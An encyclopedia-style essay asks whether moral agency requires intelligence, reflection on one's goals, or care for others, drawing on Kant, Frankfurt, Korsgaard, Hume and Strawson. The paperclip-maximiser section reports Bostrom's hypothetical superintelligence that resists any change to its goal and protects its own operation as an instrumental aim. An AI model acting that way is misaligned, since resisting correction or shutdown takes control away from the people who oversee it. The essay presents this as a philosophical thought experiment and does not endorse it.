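# Moral agents and goal-directed optimisers: how much intelligence moral agency needs, and what else it needs

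## What a moral agent is, and what a goal-directed optimiser is

A moral agent is a being whose actions can be morally right or wrong and who can be answerable for them. Healthy adult humans are the usual example. Philosophers use the term to distinguish such beings from other things that affect the world, such as storms, tools and, on most views, animals. They disagree about what makes a being a moral agent, including how much intelligence it needs, what else it needs, and whether an extremely intelligent being could fail to be one.

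Suppose ten people are killed while swimming at the mouth of a river. A flood might drown them, a shark might kill them, or a man on the bank might shoot them. A very capable machine whose only aim is to make paperclips might also kill them while dredging the river for iron. Most people would call the shooting wrong, but nobody seriously calls a flood wrong, and hardly anyone says it of a shark. The machine is harder to classify because it plans and foresees as the gunman does, yet bears the swimmers no more ill will than the flood does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that "psychopath" fits such a machine any better than it fits a nuclear weapon, since the word suggests a departure from human norms that never applied to the machine.

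### Agents and patients

Haksar's *Moral agents* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines moral agents as those who are morally accountable for at least some of their conduct. They have duties and obligations, and so they are open to praise and blame. Because the definition requires accountability for only some conduct, a woman who knocks over a vase during a seizure is still a moral agent, even though she is not accountable for that movement.

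Haksar contrasts agents with "moral recipients", to whom others owe consideration for their own sakes. The more common term is moral patient, a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. A newborn baby, for example, is a patient but not an agent. How far the two classes overlap depends on one's moral theory. Kantians, who follow Immanuel Kant, hold that persons are the only agents and the only patients, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians judge acts by the happiness and suffering they cause, so they hold that every creature that can feel has a claim to consideration, which makes many animals patients without being agents. Haksar thinks that no agent can fail to be a patient, unless perhaps one uses "moral agent" in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations. A paperclip-making machine that felt nothing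 could count as a moral agent only in that weak sense.

Current writing on AI still uses the adult human as the model of a moral agent. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, ties moral agency to inner motivation, above all to intention, and notes that this sets a high threshold. Legal agency, by contrast, is the ability to create, alter or extinguish rights and duties through one's actions. A corporation that signs contracts has legal agency, but philosophers still dispute whether it can be a moral agent.

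### The weak and the strong reading

Haksar also describes moral agents as agents whom others expect to meet the demands of morality, and he points out that this can mean several things (quoted in Arvan 2022, *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*). On the weakest reading, an agent needs only the capacity to conform to some of morality's external requirements, such as the rules against murder and theft, whatever its reasons for conforming. A man who refrains from stealing only because he fears prison, and who is unmoved by the thought that theft is wrong, is a moral agent on this reading.

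He is not a moral agent on the strong reading, which is Kant's, because a moral agent must also be able to rise above feelings and passions and act for the sake of the moral law. Haksar mentions a position in between, on which an altruistic impulse is enough. A man who returns a wallet because he feels sorry for its owner would then be a moral agent, even if he never thinks about duty.

An example in Haksar's Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows how much the strong reading requires. In it, your family rescues you from a burning house. Critics of Kant suggest that you would think better of them if they acted from affection than from duty. Kantians reply that people who rescue you from affection are not exercising their moral agency at that moment, though they may have exercised it earlier if they cultivated the affection out of a sense of duty. Kantians give this reply because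 they think some people are just lucky to have warm feelings, and that nobody earns moral credit for luck.

Whether something counts as a moral agent can depend on which sense of the term a writer uses. People say that the International Monetary Fund ought to do more for poorer countries. Haksar argues that if such demands do not reduce to demands on individuals, then part of ordinary moral language addresses agents in the weak sense only. Researchers who study machines often define moral agents in the weak sense. Arvan cites a 2020 literature survey by Cervantes and colleagues that defines an artificial moral agent as any program or robot capable of moral behaviour, or at least of avoiding immoral behaviour. Someone who calls a robot a moral agent in that sense need not disagree with a Kantian who denies that it is one. Two people may also share a standard but disagree about the facts, such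 as whether robots have an inner life.

### Optimisers and the expected-utility rule

A goal-directed optimiser is a system that selects the actions it expects to bring about most of some fixed quantity or outcome. Classical decision theory gives the selection rule an exact form, which Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, summarise. The agent lists the possible outcomes of each act, gives each outcome a number for how much it values it (its utility), and estimates how probable each outcome is if it performs the act. The expected utility of an act *a* is the sum, over its possible outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

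EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The rule is to choose the act with the highest sum.

Suppose a machine runs a factory, and its utility is the number of paperclips made. It can keep the old production line, which is certain to make 1,000 paperclips, so the expected utility is 1,000. Or it can install a new furnace, which has a 60 per cent chance of yielding 2,400 paperclips and a 40 per cent chance of breaking down after 100. The furnace's expected utility is 0.6 × 2,400 + 0.4 × 100 = 1,480, so the machine installs it.

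If the furnace is also certain to poison the people next door, the sum stays at 1,480, because the machine's utility function has no term for neighbours. A second machine follows the same rule and differs only in that its utility function subtracts 1,000 for the poisoning, so it gets 480 for the furnace and keeps the old line.

Müller and Cannon add that decision theory is a normative theory of how rational people should choose, and a poor guide to how people actually choose. AI researchers have adopted it as a design principle. Engineers build a system that optimises and give it an objective, which then stays the same however good the system becomes at reaching it. The mathematics allows an agent to revise its utilities, but the literature has paid very little attention to that possibility. An optimiser in this sense does not need general intelligence. A chess program is an optimiser, even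 though it has no information about anything beyond the board.

### The paperclip maximiser

The machine at the river is a version of a well-known thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, might have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Such a machine would resist any attempt to change its goal. He described how well-meaning programmers might create one by making a serious mistake in designing its goal system, after which it would turn first the earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

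Bostrom presented the paper at a conference in the summer of 2003. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had already mentioned a machine that makes endless paperclips on an internet mailing list that March. Since conference papers take months to prepare, the dates do not settle who had the idea first. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, credits Yudkowsky with the first mention and records a disagreement about the moral of the story. Many readers thought it was about people who give a machine the wrong instruction. Yudkowsky has since said he meant a machine whose designers give it some other goal, but whose internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans. The page says paperclips were chosen because they carry no emotional charge. Nobody is likely to build such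 a machine, and paperclips are harmless in themselves.

A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it serves another goal. The paperclip maximiser has a single final goal, making paperclips, and many instrumental ones, such as acquiring iron, electricity and factories and staying in operation. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses survival to show that the same aim can be either kind. Humans often value their survival for itself. A machine might not, but it might still protect itself because it can do more for its final goal if it is still running. It would usually also protect the final goal from change, since a machine that no longer had the goal of making paperclips would make fewer of them. Bostrom had remarked in the 2003 paper that it is often not obvious how to identify a person's top goal, and that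 people may not have one.

### Four questions about a killing

To ask whether the flood, the shark, the gunman or the machine did something "immoral" is to ask several things at once. Four questions need separate answers:

- Is the outcome bad? This concerns a state of the world, and it can arise where there is no agent at all. Ten deaths by flood are as bad for the victims as ten deaths by rifle.
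- Is the act wrong? This asks whether the act broke a moral requirement that applied to whoever performed it.
- Is the agent blameworthy? This asks whether others may fairly hold the act against the agent.
- Is the agent's character bad? This concerns lasting traits and motives, which may or may not show in a particular act.

Whether an outcome is bad, whether the act was wrong and whether the agent deserves blame are separate questions, and their answers can differ. If a poisoner's intended victim never touches the glass, nobody dies, but the poisoner has still acted wrongly and deserves blame. A nurse who gives a lethal injection from a bottle that the manufacturer mislabelled has caused a terrible outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether her act was wrong, but hardly anyone would blame her.

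Accounts of responsibility usually explain the nurse's innocence with two conditions that an agent must meet to be responsible. In Arvan's version, the control condition requires that the agent was able to choose whether to do the act, and the epistemic condition requires that the agent was aware of the act's moral implications. The nurse does not meet the epistemic condition. Philosophers disagree about exactly what each condition demands, and some hold that nobody ever meets the control condition, because causes beyond our control, or luck, settle everything we do.

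Young children make it harder to say how wrongness relates to blame. Haksar observes in his Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that people tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and may even punish it if that does some good, but do not think it deserves to suffer for what it did. This seems to conflict with a claim that *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* treats as comparatively uncontroversial, that whatever is subject to moral standards is also accountable under them. One way to accept both is to say that the child is an agent only in the weak sense, and that being told what it ought to do is partly how it learns to be more than that. People also separate wrongness from blame when they judge machines. According to a 2021 study by Kneer and Stuart, which Arvan cites, people readily treat the acts of simple AI systems as wrongful but tend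 to blame only systems sophisticated enough to understand what others are thinking.

A person can also have a good character without deserving moral credit for it. Haksar recounts Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the innocence of his fellow philosopher G. E. Moore might be lovable but deserved no moral credit, because Moore had never had to fight for it. David Hume's followers connect character and credit more closely. They hold that a person deserves blame for causing misery as long as the conduct came from the person's character and was not an accident, however the person acquired that character.

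### Two senses of intelligence and two claims about it

"Intelligence" also has more than one meaning. Bostrom uses it to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. This is instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never minds pain due on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man might still plan flawlessly and so count as highly intelligent. General intelligence is broader, meaning cognitive ability across practically all domains. Müller and Cannon argue that it would include the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them, as humans sometimes do.

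People who connect intelligence with morality may be making either of two claims. The necessity claim is that only a highly intelligent being can be a moral agent. The sufficiency claim is that a sufficiently intelligent being would act well. Neither implies the other. An unintelligent creature that was still morally responsible for its acts would refute the necessity claim but not the sufficiency claim. A brilliant murderer is a difficulty only for the sufficiency claim, since his crimes don't show that an unintelligent being could be a moral agent. His guilt also shows that a moral agent can behave immorally, since only a moral agent can be guilty of murder.

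The claim that moral agency requires high intelligence is vague until someone specifies how much intelligence counts as high. It most naturally suggests a cut-off, with moral agents above it and everything else below. Simoneau-Gilbert (2025) argues against such threshold views in *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?*, a thesis that examines capacities for knowledge and for self-control. Without a threshold, the claim would have to be one of degree, perhaps that more intelligent beings are more fully moral agents.

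Anyone assessing the sufficiency claim risks confusing knowing what is right with doing it. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could answer ethical questions more accurately than humans, to the extent that reasoning and evidence can answer them, but he still thought its designers would have to supply its motivations. His later orthogonality thesis, that a being could have almost any final goal however intelligent it was, contradicts the sufficiency claim for instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon think the thesis would need substantial new arguments to cover general intelligence, if that includes the ability to question one's own goals.

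## The view that a moral agent must be able to judge its own goals

In the example of the paperclip factory, the machine that installed the furnace followed the expected-utility rule without a mistake. It did not evaluate whether paperclips were worth making, and the rule did not require it to. According to a long tradition in moral philosophy, a being that cannot question its goals and decide whether to keep them is not a moral agent, however well it calculates.

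The case for this view starts from what people do when they make moral demands. Someone who shouts at the gunman on the river bank to stop is demanding that he give up his aim, not advising him that his rifle will jam or that poison would be cheaper. It only makes sense to demand this of someone who can judge the aim and reject it. A being that can reason only about means could follow advice about rifles, and it might stop shooting if somebody threatened to shoot it, since being shot would interfere with its plans. But it could never stop because the aim was wrong, so there would be little point in telling it so, and it would seem unfair to blame it for not stopping.

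### Kant on means, ends and autonomy

Immanuel Kant built this thought into his account of morality. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) he distinguished hypothetical from categorical imperatives. A hypothetical imperative applies to you only if you want a particular thing. If you want to catch the early train, you should set an alarm, but you lose that reason to set it if you stop caring about the train. A categorical imperative applies to you whatever you want. The rule against murder is categorical on Kant's view, because it applies even to a man who wants his uncle's money and could get it by killing him.

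Skill at finding means is skill at following hypothetical imperatives. Kant compared a doctor who knows how to cure a man with a poisoner who knows how to kill him. Purely as know-how, their instructions are equally good, because both achieve their purpose. Kant also thought that a cool head makes a villain more dangerous and more abominable in our eyes. Getting better at finding means helps both the doctor and the poisoner, but it gives neither a reason to prefer curing to killing.

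Moral agents also need autonomy, which for Kant meant giving oneself the law one acts on. Korsgaard (1992), in *The Sources of Normativity*, reconstructs his argument. Nothing outside a free will determines it, and Kant counted a person's own desires as outside the will. Yet a will must act on some principle, because to choose is to choose for a reason, and reasons come from principles. A free will must supply this principle itself, because it would not be free if anything outside it imposed the principle. We can say in advance only that the principle must have the form of a law. The categorical imperative, which tells one to act only on a maxim that one can will as a law, adds nothing to this requirement. A maxim is a person's own principle of action, combining an act with its purpose.

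Korsgaard thinks that even pursuing the means to a goal depends on being able to judge that goal. Erkan (2025) sets out her reasoning in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy’s Objective Value*. The fact that an alarm will wake a traveller in time for her train gives her a reason to set it only if she treats her decision to catch the train as having some authority over her. Otherwise she has merely noticed a connection between alarms and trains. Followers of David Hume disagree, because they think that wanting to catch the train is enough to give her a reason.

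### The false promise

Kant gives the example of a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, uses a version in which Karli, who wants money to travel, considers lying to her friend Jan. To apply Kant's test, Karli states her maxim: "I will make a false promise in order to get money to travel." She then imagines a world in which everyone with that purpose does the same, and asks whether her maxim runs into a contradiction there, regardless of whether she would like to live in such a world.

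Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction is. On the logical reading, the practice of promising would have collapsed in that world, so nobody could make a promise, and Karli cannot even conceive of everyone acting on her maxim. This works for promises but not for murder, because killing does not depend on a shared practice and would remain possible however many people did it. On the teleological reading, murder contradicts a purpose that rational beings have by nature, such as happiness, but this requires assuming that they have such purposes. Olson prefers the practical reading, which Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill defend. If everyone short of money lied to get it, Jan would not believe Karli and the lie would fail. Karli would be willing both her end and a world in which her means to it doesn't work. The practical reading also covers killing for money, because if everyone did that,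 somebody would soon kill the killer for the same money.

The test applies to the act and its purpose together, as Korsgaard shows with an example from Plato. A man who refuses to return a friend's weapon because he wants it for himself acts wrongly. He would do nothing wrong if he refused because the friend had gone mad and might hurt someone, or if the weapon he wanted to keep were his own. So neither refusing to return the weapon nor wanting it is wrong in itself, but refusing to return it in order to keep it is wrong.

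The result of the test depends on how one words the maxim. If Karli's maxim were to lie to a friend called Jan on the third of March, everyone could adopt it without much damage to the practice of promising. Olson has designed a logic in which a machine could run the test. It replaces names with variables and leaves special circumstances out of the maxim, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want. A human has to judge which features matter. A program that always reached Kant's verdicts would not be autonomous for that reason alone. Kant's agent works out that the false promise fails the test and takes that as her reason not to make it, even though she still wants the money.

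### Frankfurt's three addicts

A person can judge her goals without using Kant's test or any other moral test. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, described this capacity in terms of desires alone. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better. The doctor does not want to take the drug, and might make sure beforehand that he cannot get it.

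The doctor does not want to act on the craving, but people often do want to act on a particular desire. A man with a deadline wants to act on his desire to work. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's will, and he calls wanting a particular desire to be one's will a second-order volition. Only beings with second-order volitions are persons in his sense. He calls beings that have desires but no second-order volitions wantons, and he thinks they include all non-human animals with desires, very young children and perhaps some adults.

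Frankfurt illustrates the difference with three addicts, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates his craving and fights it. He has conflicting desires to take the drug and to abstain, but he sides with the desire to abstain, so he can truthfully say that he takes the drug against his will. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. The willing addict is delighted to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. He could not have had a different will, because he would take the drug whatever he thought of the craving. Frankfurt nevertheless holds that he may be morally responsible for taking it, because he has made the craving his own. Even if somebody else deliberately got him addicted, both of them may be fully responsible.

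Frankfurt writes that a wanton "may possess and employ rational faculties of a high order". The wanton addict might spend weeks planning how to get hold of the drug, forging prescriptions and outwitting the police. He is still not a person, because he never considers whether he wants the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt concludes that the essence of being a person lies in the will and not in reason. Reason is still necessary, because only a rational being can become aware of its own will and criticise it. On his account, a person therefore needs some intelligence, but no amount of intelligence is enough on its own.

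Being a person in this sense is not enough to be a moral agent. Frankfurt notes that second-order volitions need not have anything to do with morality and that people may form them capriciously. A thief who wants his greed to overcome his timidity has such a volition. A paperclip maximiser that protects its goal from change might seem to have one too, though it does so only as a means to more paperclips.

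Taylor (1976), in *Responsibility for Self*, comes closer to moral agency by distinguishing weak from strong evaluation. A man who wants both to eat and to swim, and puts off lunch so that he can do both, evaluates his desires weakly. Strong evaluation means judging a desire to be base, cowardly or unworthy, and a man may refuse to act on a desire he judges this way even when it conflicts with nothing else he wants. A machine that schedules several goals evaluates them weakly, however complicated the schedule.

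### Why a higher-order desire should have the last word

Frankfurt's unwilling addict identifies with his desire to stay off the drug because he has a second-order volition in favour of it. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is itself only a desire, so forming one just adds another desire to the conflict without settling it. The addict could be a wanton about his second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. If he needs a third-order desire to decide between them, he will need a fourth-order desire to support the third, and so on.

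Frankfurt anticipated this regress. He wrote that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, no further question remains open at any higher level. Watson found this arbitrary, since it amounts to refusing to ask further questions. In a later essay, Frankfurt compared the decisive person with someone checking a sum. She stops after a few checks agree because she is confident that more checking would give the same answer, and stopping there does not seem arbitrary. The comparison helps, but a sum has a correct answer, and it is not obvious what the equivalent is when a person checks her desires.

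Watson's own answer is that some motives are values rather than mere desires. To value something is to judge it good, and people can want things they do not value. His examples are a mother with a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet. Neither thinks the urge is any reason to act on it. On Watson's view, someone acts freely when her values determine what she does. He adds that people usually ask which course of action is most worth taking, rather than which of their desires they would like to act on.

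He explains the difference using decision theory. On Hume's picture, reason calculates probabilities and expected utilities, but something else supplies the values used in the calculation. On Plato's picture, reason also judges what is valuable and by how much. The machine in the paperclip factory has reason only in Hume's sense. It can calculate that the furnace is worth 1,480 paperclips, but it never judged that poisoning the neighbours doesn't matter, because its utility function fixed that beforehand.

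Watson therefore keeps the idea that free agents assess their goals but gives up the hierarchy of desires. He takes a person's values to be the ends and principles that she would say, in a cool and honest moment, define a good and defensible life. Someone can still judge their goals in this way without judging them morally, because a committed racist could put forward his principles just as coolly and honestly.

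### Korsgaard's argument from reflection to morality

Korsgaard thinks an animal acts on its desires without attending to them, whereas a human can notice a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. As long as a person goes on reflecting, they cannot act until they have an answer. To call a desire a reason is to say that it has passed this test, which Korsgaard calls reflective endorsement.

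Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, asked why the reflecting self has to decide anything, rather than just watch what the unreflective self does, and why it has to decide on the basis of general reasons. Korsgaard answers the first question by arguing that humans cannot avoid choosing, since a person who resolves to stand still has chosen to do so. She answers the second by denying that anyone could have a reason that held for only a moment, because the self that acts on reasons cannot exist that briefly.

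Korsgaard thinks that a person needs a principle to endorse or reject a desire, and that this principle comes from the person's practical identity. A practical identity is a description under which someone values herself and finds her life worth living, such as mother, Catholic or somebody's friend. Obligations come from what an identity forbids. A psychiatrist, for example, must not betray her patients' confidences, because if she did, she could no longer think of herself in the way that made her work worth doing. Korsgaard also concludes, against Frankfurt, that no reflective person can simply be a wanton, because even a man who does whatever he feels like is following the principle of treating the desire of the moment as a reason.

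This does not yet establish morality. Korsgaard distinguishes the categorical imperative, which requires only that one act on some law, from the moral law, which requires acting on principles that all rational beings could agree to act on together. An egoist who follows the law of his own long-term interest satisfies the categorical imperative. To get from there to morality, Korsgaard asks why any practical identity matters. A psychiatrist can leave her profession, but nobody can give up every practical identity and still have reasons to act. People need a practical identity because they are human, which for Korsgaard means being reflective animals that cannot act without reasons. Anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons therefore relies on the importance of her own humanity, and must value it for its own sake.

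It does not follow that she must value anyone else's. Consistency might make a thief admit that his victim's purposes matter to the victim, just as his own matter to him, without giving him any reason to care about them. Korsgaard accepts this but argues that reasons are not private to begin with. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that there could be no language that only one person could understand. A word has a meaning only if it can be used wrongly, and a speaker whose word meant whatever seemed right to him could never use it wrongly. Korsgaard thinks reasons are like meanings in this respect, so anything one person can treat as a reason must be something others could share.

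Korsgaard supports this with everyday cases. If someone calls your name in the street, you either stop or have to ignore him, and if you hurry on you will probably offer an excuse. Suppose a man is tormenting a stranger, and the stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" According to Korsgaard, the man realises that he would not only dislike it but also think his tormentor had a reason to stop, so he must admit that he has a reason to stop now.

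This is the weakest part of the argument. As Korsgaard anticipates, an egoist can reply that people's readiness to respond to one another is just a fact about their psychology. Even if Wittgenstein was right, he showed only that others must be able to understand a person's reasons, and people can understand a reason without having to act on it. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, reports something like a consensus that nobody can derive substantive moral requirements from an account of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial. Samuel thinks this objection misses Korsgaard's main purpose, which was to explain why moral facts have a grip on the people they apply to.

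Samuel has a different worry, about duties to other people. If a woman promises herself that she will smile at strangers more, and then fails to smile at one, she has broken a promise that concerns the stranger, but she hasn't wronged him. If all obligation begins with obligation to oneself, cruelty looks like the same kind of failure. The cruel person would have let himself down, and it would be hard to explain why the victim in particular has a complaint.

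### A Mafioso with a code

The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who commented on Korsgaard's lectures, offered a counterexample to the claim that reflection leads to morality. He described a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires something hideous and the Mafioso is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because he could not live with himself if he failed. He has a practical identity, tests his impulses against it, and feels its demands as obligations. If Korsgaard is right about where obligation comes from, the Mafioso seems to have an obligation to kill.

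Korsgaard conceded in her published reply that the Mafioso's obligation is in a sense real. She had already said in the lectures that valuing humanity does not cancel the demands of narrower identities or always override them. But she thinks the Mafioso has stopped reflecting too soon. If he asked why it matters that he be strong and honourable, he would find that it matters only because his humanity does. That would commit him to valuing humanity in general, and so to giving up his way of life.

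Her reply depends on the argument that valuing his own humanity commits a person to valuing everyone's. If that argument fails, the Mafioso can reflect on his goals indefinitely and remain a Mafioso. His case is still consistent with the view that moral agents must be able to judge their goals, because he is a moral agent who can judge his own but does so badly. That ability is one reason why people would hold him responsible for the killings. His case is a problem for the view that a being able to reflect on its goals will therefore have good ones.

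### Why be an agent at all?

Korsgaard put her argument in a new form in *Self-Constitution* (2009). *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, summarises and criticises this version. Some things have standards built into them. A house is for shelter, so a house with a leaking roof is a bad house, and nobody can build a house without trying to keep the rain out. Korsgaard thinks action has built-in standards too. To act, a person must be the cause of her own movements, and for that she has to be a unified self and not a set of conflicting impulses. In her view, people unify themselves by following the hypothetical and categorical imperatives. Philosophers call this position constitutivism, because it derives what people ought to do from what constitutes action.

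David Enoch attacked constitutivism in a 2006 article, three years before the book appeared. He imagined a shmagent, a being that behaves much as agents do but has no interest in constituting itself as an agent. If someone tells it that it is failing as an agent, it answers that it is happy to be a shmagent. Someone already playing chess has a reason to aim at checkmate only if he has a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the same is true of agency. Paul Guyer makes a related objection, discussed by Erkan, that Korsgaard has to say why anyone should care about being an agent. If she answers that agency is objectively valuable, she is relying on the kind of unexplained value she set out to do without.

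Korsgaard argues that agency, unlike chess, is not optional. Her defenders add that anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do, which is weighing reasons. But *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* reports that Matthew Silverstein has pointed out that this does not make agency inescapable. A person who can escape agency only by exercising it can still escape, by taking one last action of the right sort. The dissertation adds that the ability to choose does not by itself give anyone a reason to choose one thing over another, and that people have no use for this ability until they value something.

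These objections seriously weaken the claim that agency gives morality its authority, but they do much less to weaken the claim that a moral agent must be able to examine its ends, because a shmagent that asks whether it has any reason to be an agent is already examining one of its ends.

### Whether anyone can be wholeheartedly evil

If acting well is what unifies an agent, then a wicked person must be less unified. Korsgaard accepts this and writes that someone who acts immorally "is less of an agent" (quoted in *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality*). This seems wrong, because the gunman at the river may be calm, organised and fully committed to what he is doing. And if his wickedness makes him less of an agent, it seems that the worse he gets, the less anyone can blame him. Henry Sidgwick made a similar objection to Kant in the nineteenth century. He argued that if a will is free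 only when it follows the moral law, then wrongdoers never act freely, and nobody is responsible for doing wrong.

Kantians usually answer Sidgwick by saying that freedom is the capacity to follow the moral law, which a person has whether or not she uses it. Kant himself, in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), described an evil person as someone who recognises the moral law and freely puts self-love ahead of it. Such a person has judged his goals and ranked them wrongly. Korsgaard answers that agency comes in degrees. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, and a wrongdoer is still trying to do what every agent does, though he does it badly. Her extreme case, borrowed from Plato, is a tyrant ruled by a single obsession. He looks unified because everything he does serves the obsession, but he does not govern himself.

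Kant's answer explains responsibility better. It makes the gunman fully responsible, because he could have ranked his ends differently. Korsgaard has to say that a composed, efficient killer is less unified than he appears, and the only evidence for this seems to be that he kills people.

### How much intelligence this takes, and of what kind

None of these philosophers thinks that a moral agent has to be clever by human standards. When Korsgaard calls the human mind reflective, she means the structure that makes it possible to be thoughtful, which even people who are not thoughtful have. Kant held that someone with no experience of the world can still ask whether he could will his maxim as a law, and that nobody needs science or philosophy to know how to be honest. Almost every adult qualifies on these terms, and more education doesn't make someone more of a moral agent.

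The requirement is still demanding in other ways. A being must be able to think about its own desires, not only about the world, and it needs some idea of a reason so that it can ask whether a desire is a reason to act. On Kant's version it must also be able to generalise, since Karli has to work out what would happen to promises if everyone lied. Finally, its conclusion must be able to change what it does. Otherwise, a being that condemned its goals would still be driven by all of them, as the unwilling addict is driven by the desire for the drug.

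Instrumental intelligence is no substitute for these abilities. A slow-witted man who is ashamed of his temper and tries to control it would meet the requirement, while a system that could outplan every human but could not question its goals would fail it. If general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, as Müller and Cannon suggest, a moral agent needs at least that part of it. Even so, a system might revise its goals only to serve a further goal that it never questioned, as Taylor's hungry swimmer does when he postpones his lunch.

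## The view that a moral agent must be able to care about others and answer to them

The second machine in the paperclip factory kept the old production line because its utility function subtracted 1,000 for poisoning the people next door. A considerate neighbour would have done the same. But the machine would have poisoned them for a furnace expected to yield 2,001 paperclips, and their complaints would not have changed the deduction. Someone who cared about his neighbours would also respond to things nobody had listed in advance, such as the noise or a frightened child, and would feel he owed them an explanation.

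According to a second tradition in moral philosophy, an efficient optimiser falls short of moral agency because it does not care about others and cannot answer to them. More reasoning power would not supply either ability, since Cohen's Mafioso might reflect for years without starting to care about the people he kills.

### Hume on reason and sentiment

David Hume made the classic case for this view in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). He argued that reason can only work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and discover causes and effects, and that neither makes anyone act. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out how much will settle his debts, but if he did not care about his debts, the correct total would not move him to pay them. In the section containing this example, *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave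 of the passions". He counted calm desires, such as kindness to children, among the passions, and thought people mistake them for reason because they cause so little disturbance. The "ought" is puzzling, since Hume thought reason could not be anything else. G. J. Mattey, in a commentary on the passage, suggests he meant that we ought to regard reason as a slave.

Reasoning can still remove a desire that depends on a mistake. If a man wants a piece of fruit because he thinks it is delicious, he will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't. But Hume thought that if the man's beliefs are true and his plan will work, his desire is not contrary to reason. He wrote that it would not be contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of his finger. The paperclip maximiser might have only true beliefs and flawless plans, so Hume could not call it irrational,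 and if it lacks anything, it must be a sentiment.

Hume then argued that moral convictions do not come from reason alone, because they influence what people do and reason alone cannot. This assumes that moral convictions move people by themselves, which seems false of anyone who knows that an act is wrong and does not care. He also gave the example of an oak that drops an acorn, which grows into a sapling that eventually overshadows and kills its parent. Hume thought the relations between sapling and oak were the same as those between a man and the father he murders, yet nobody calls the sapling wicked. He replied to the objection that the man chose to kill by saying that this is only a difference in what caused the death. He concluded that we find the wickedness of the murder only when we attend to our own disapproval of it.

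Hume dismisses the appeal to choice too quickly. The murderer knew that his victim was his father and understood what death would mean to him, whereas the sapling understood nothing. A rationalist can say that reason can discover this difference between them.

Hume's account of sympathy is the more useful part of his work for understanding moral agents. He wrote that when we see the signs of another person's pain, we form an idea of it so lively that we start to feel some of the pain ourselves. Because we sympathise more with those close to us, we correct our judgements by imagining how things look from a standpoint others can share. Hume also thought that virtuous acts need some motive other than the thought that they are virtuous, such as a father's affection for his child. So he would have admired the family who rescued you from the burning house out of affection, without asking whether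 they had cultivated that affection from duty. A being without sympathy would lack many of these motives, and it would not feel what leads others to condemn cruelty. Philosophers disagree about whether such a feeling would have to be conscious.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

Sympathy alone does not make anyone answerable for what they do. P. F. Strawson explained answerability in "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) by describing how people react to one another. If a man treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if he acted out of contempt. Strawson called resentment a reactive attitude. Such attitudes respond to the good, ill or indifferent will that people show towards each other (Mason 2013, *Attitudes, Reactive*). They also include gratitude, indignation on behalf of others, and guilt, which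 people direct at themselves. Hieronymi's *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* contrasts them with frustration, relief and disappointment, which people can feel about a machine or the weather.

Resentment involves a demand that others show us some regard, but Strawson was not very clear about how much. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he usually wrote of goodwill but sometimes of affection or esteem, and we can hardly demand affection from a stranger.

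People stop resenting an injury for two different kinds of reason. If someone trod on your hand because they didn't see it or were pushed, they showed no ill will, but you still expect them to be careful in future. If they are a small child or severely deranged, you may stop holding them to that expectation at all. Strawson called this stance the objective attitude. You see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. You may pity, fear, fight or negotiate with them, but you cannot really quarrel with them.

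Most people would take the objective attitude to the machine dredging the river. They might offer it iron from somewhere else or try to cut off its power, and they would be frustrated if this failed, but demanding an apology would make no sense. The police might negotiate with the gunman in much the same way. But the swimmers' families could also condemn him and expect remorse, and they would have a further grievance if he felt none.

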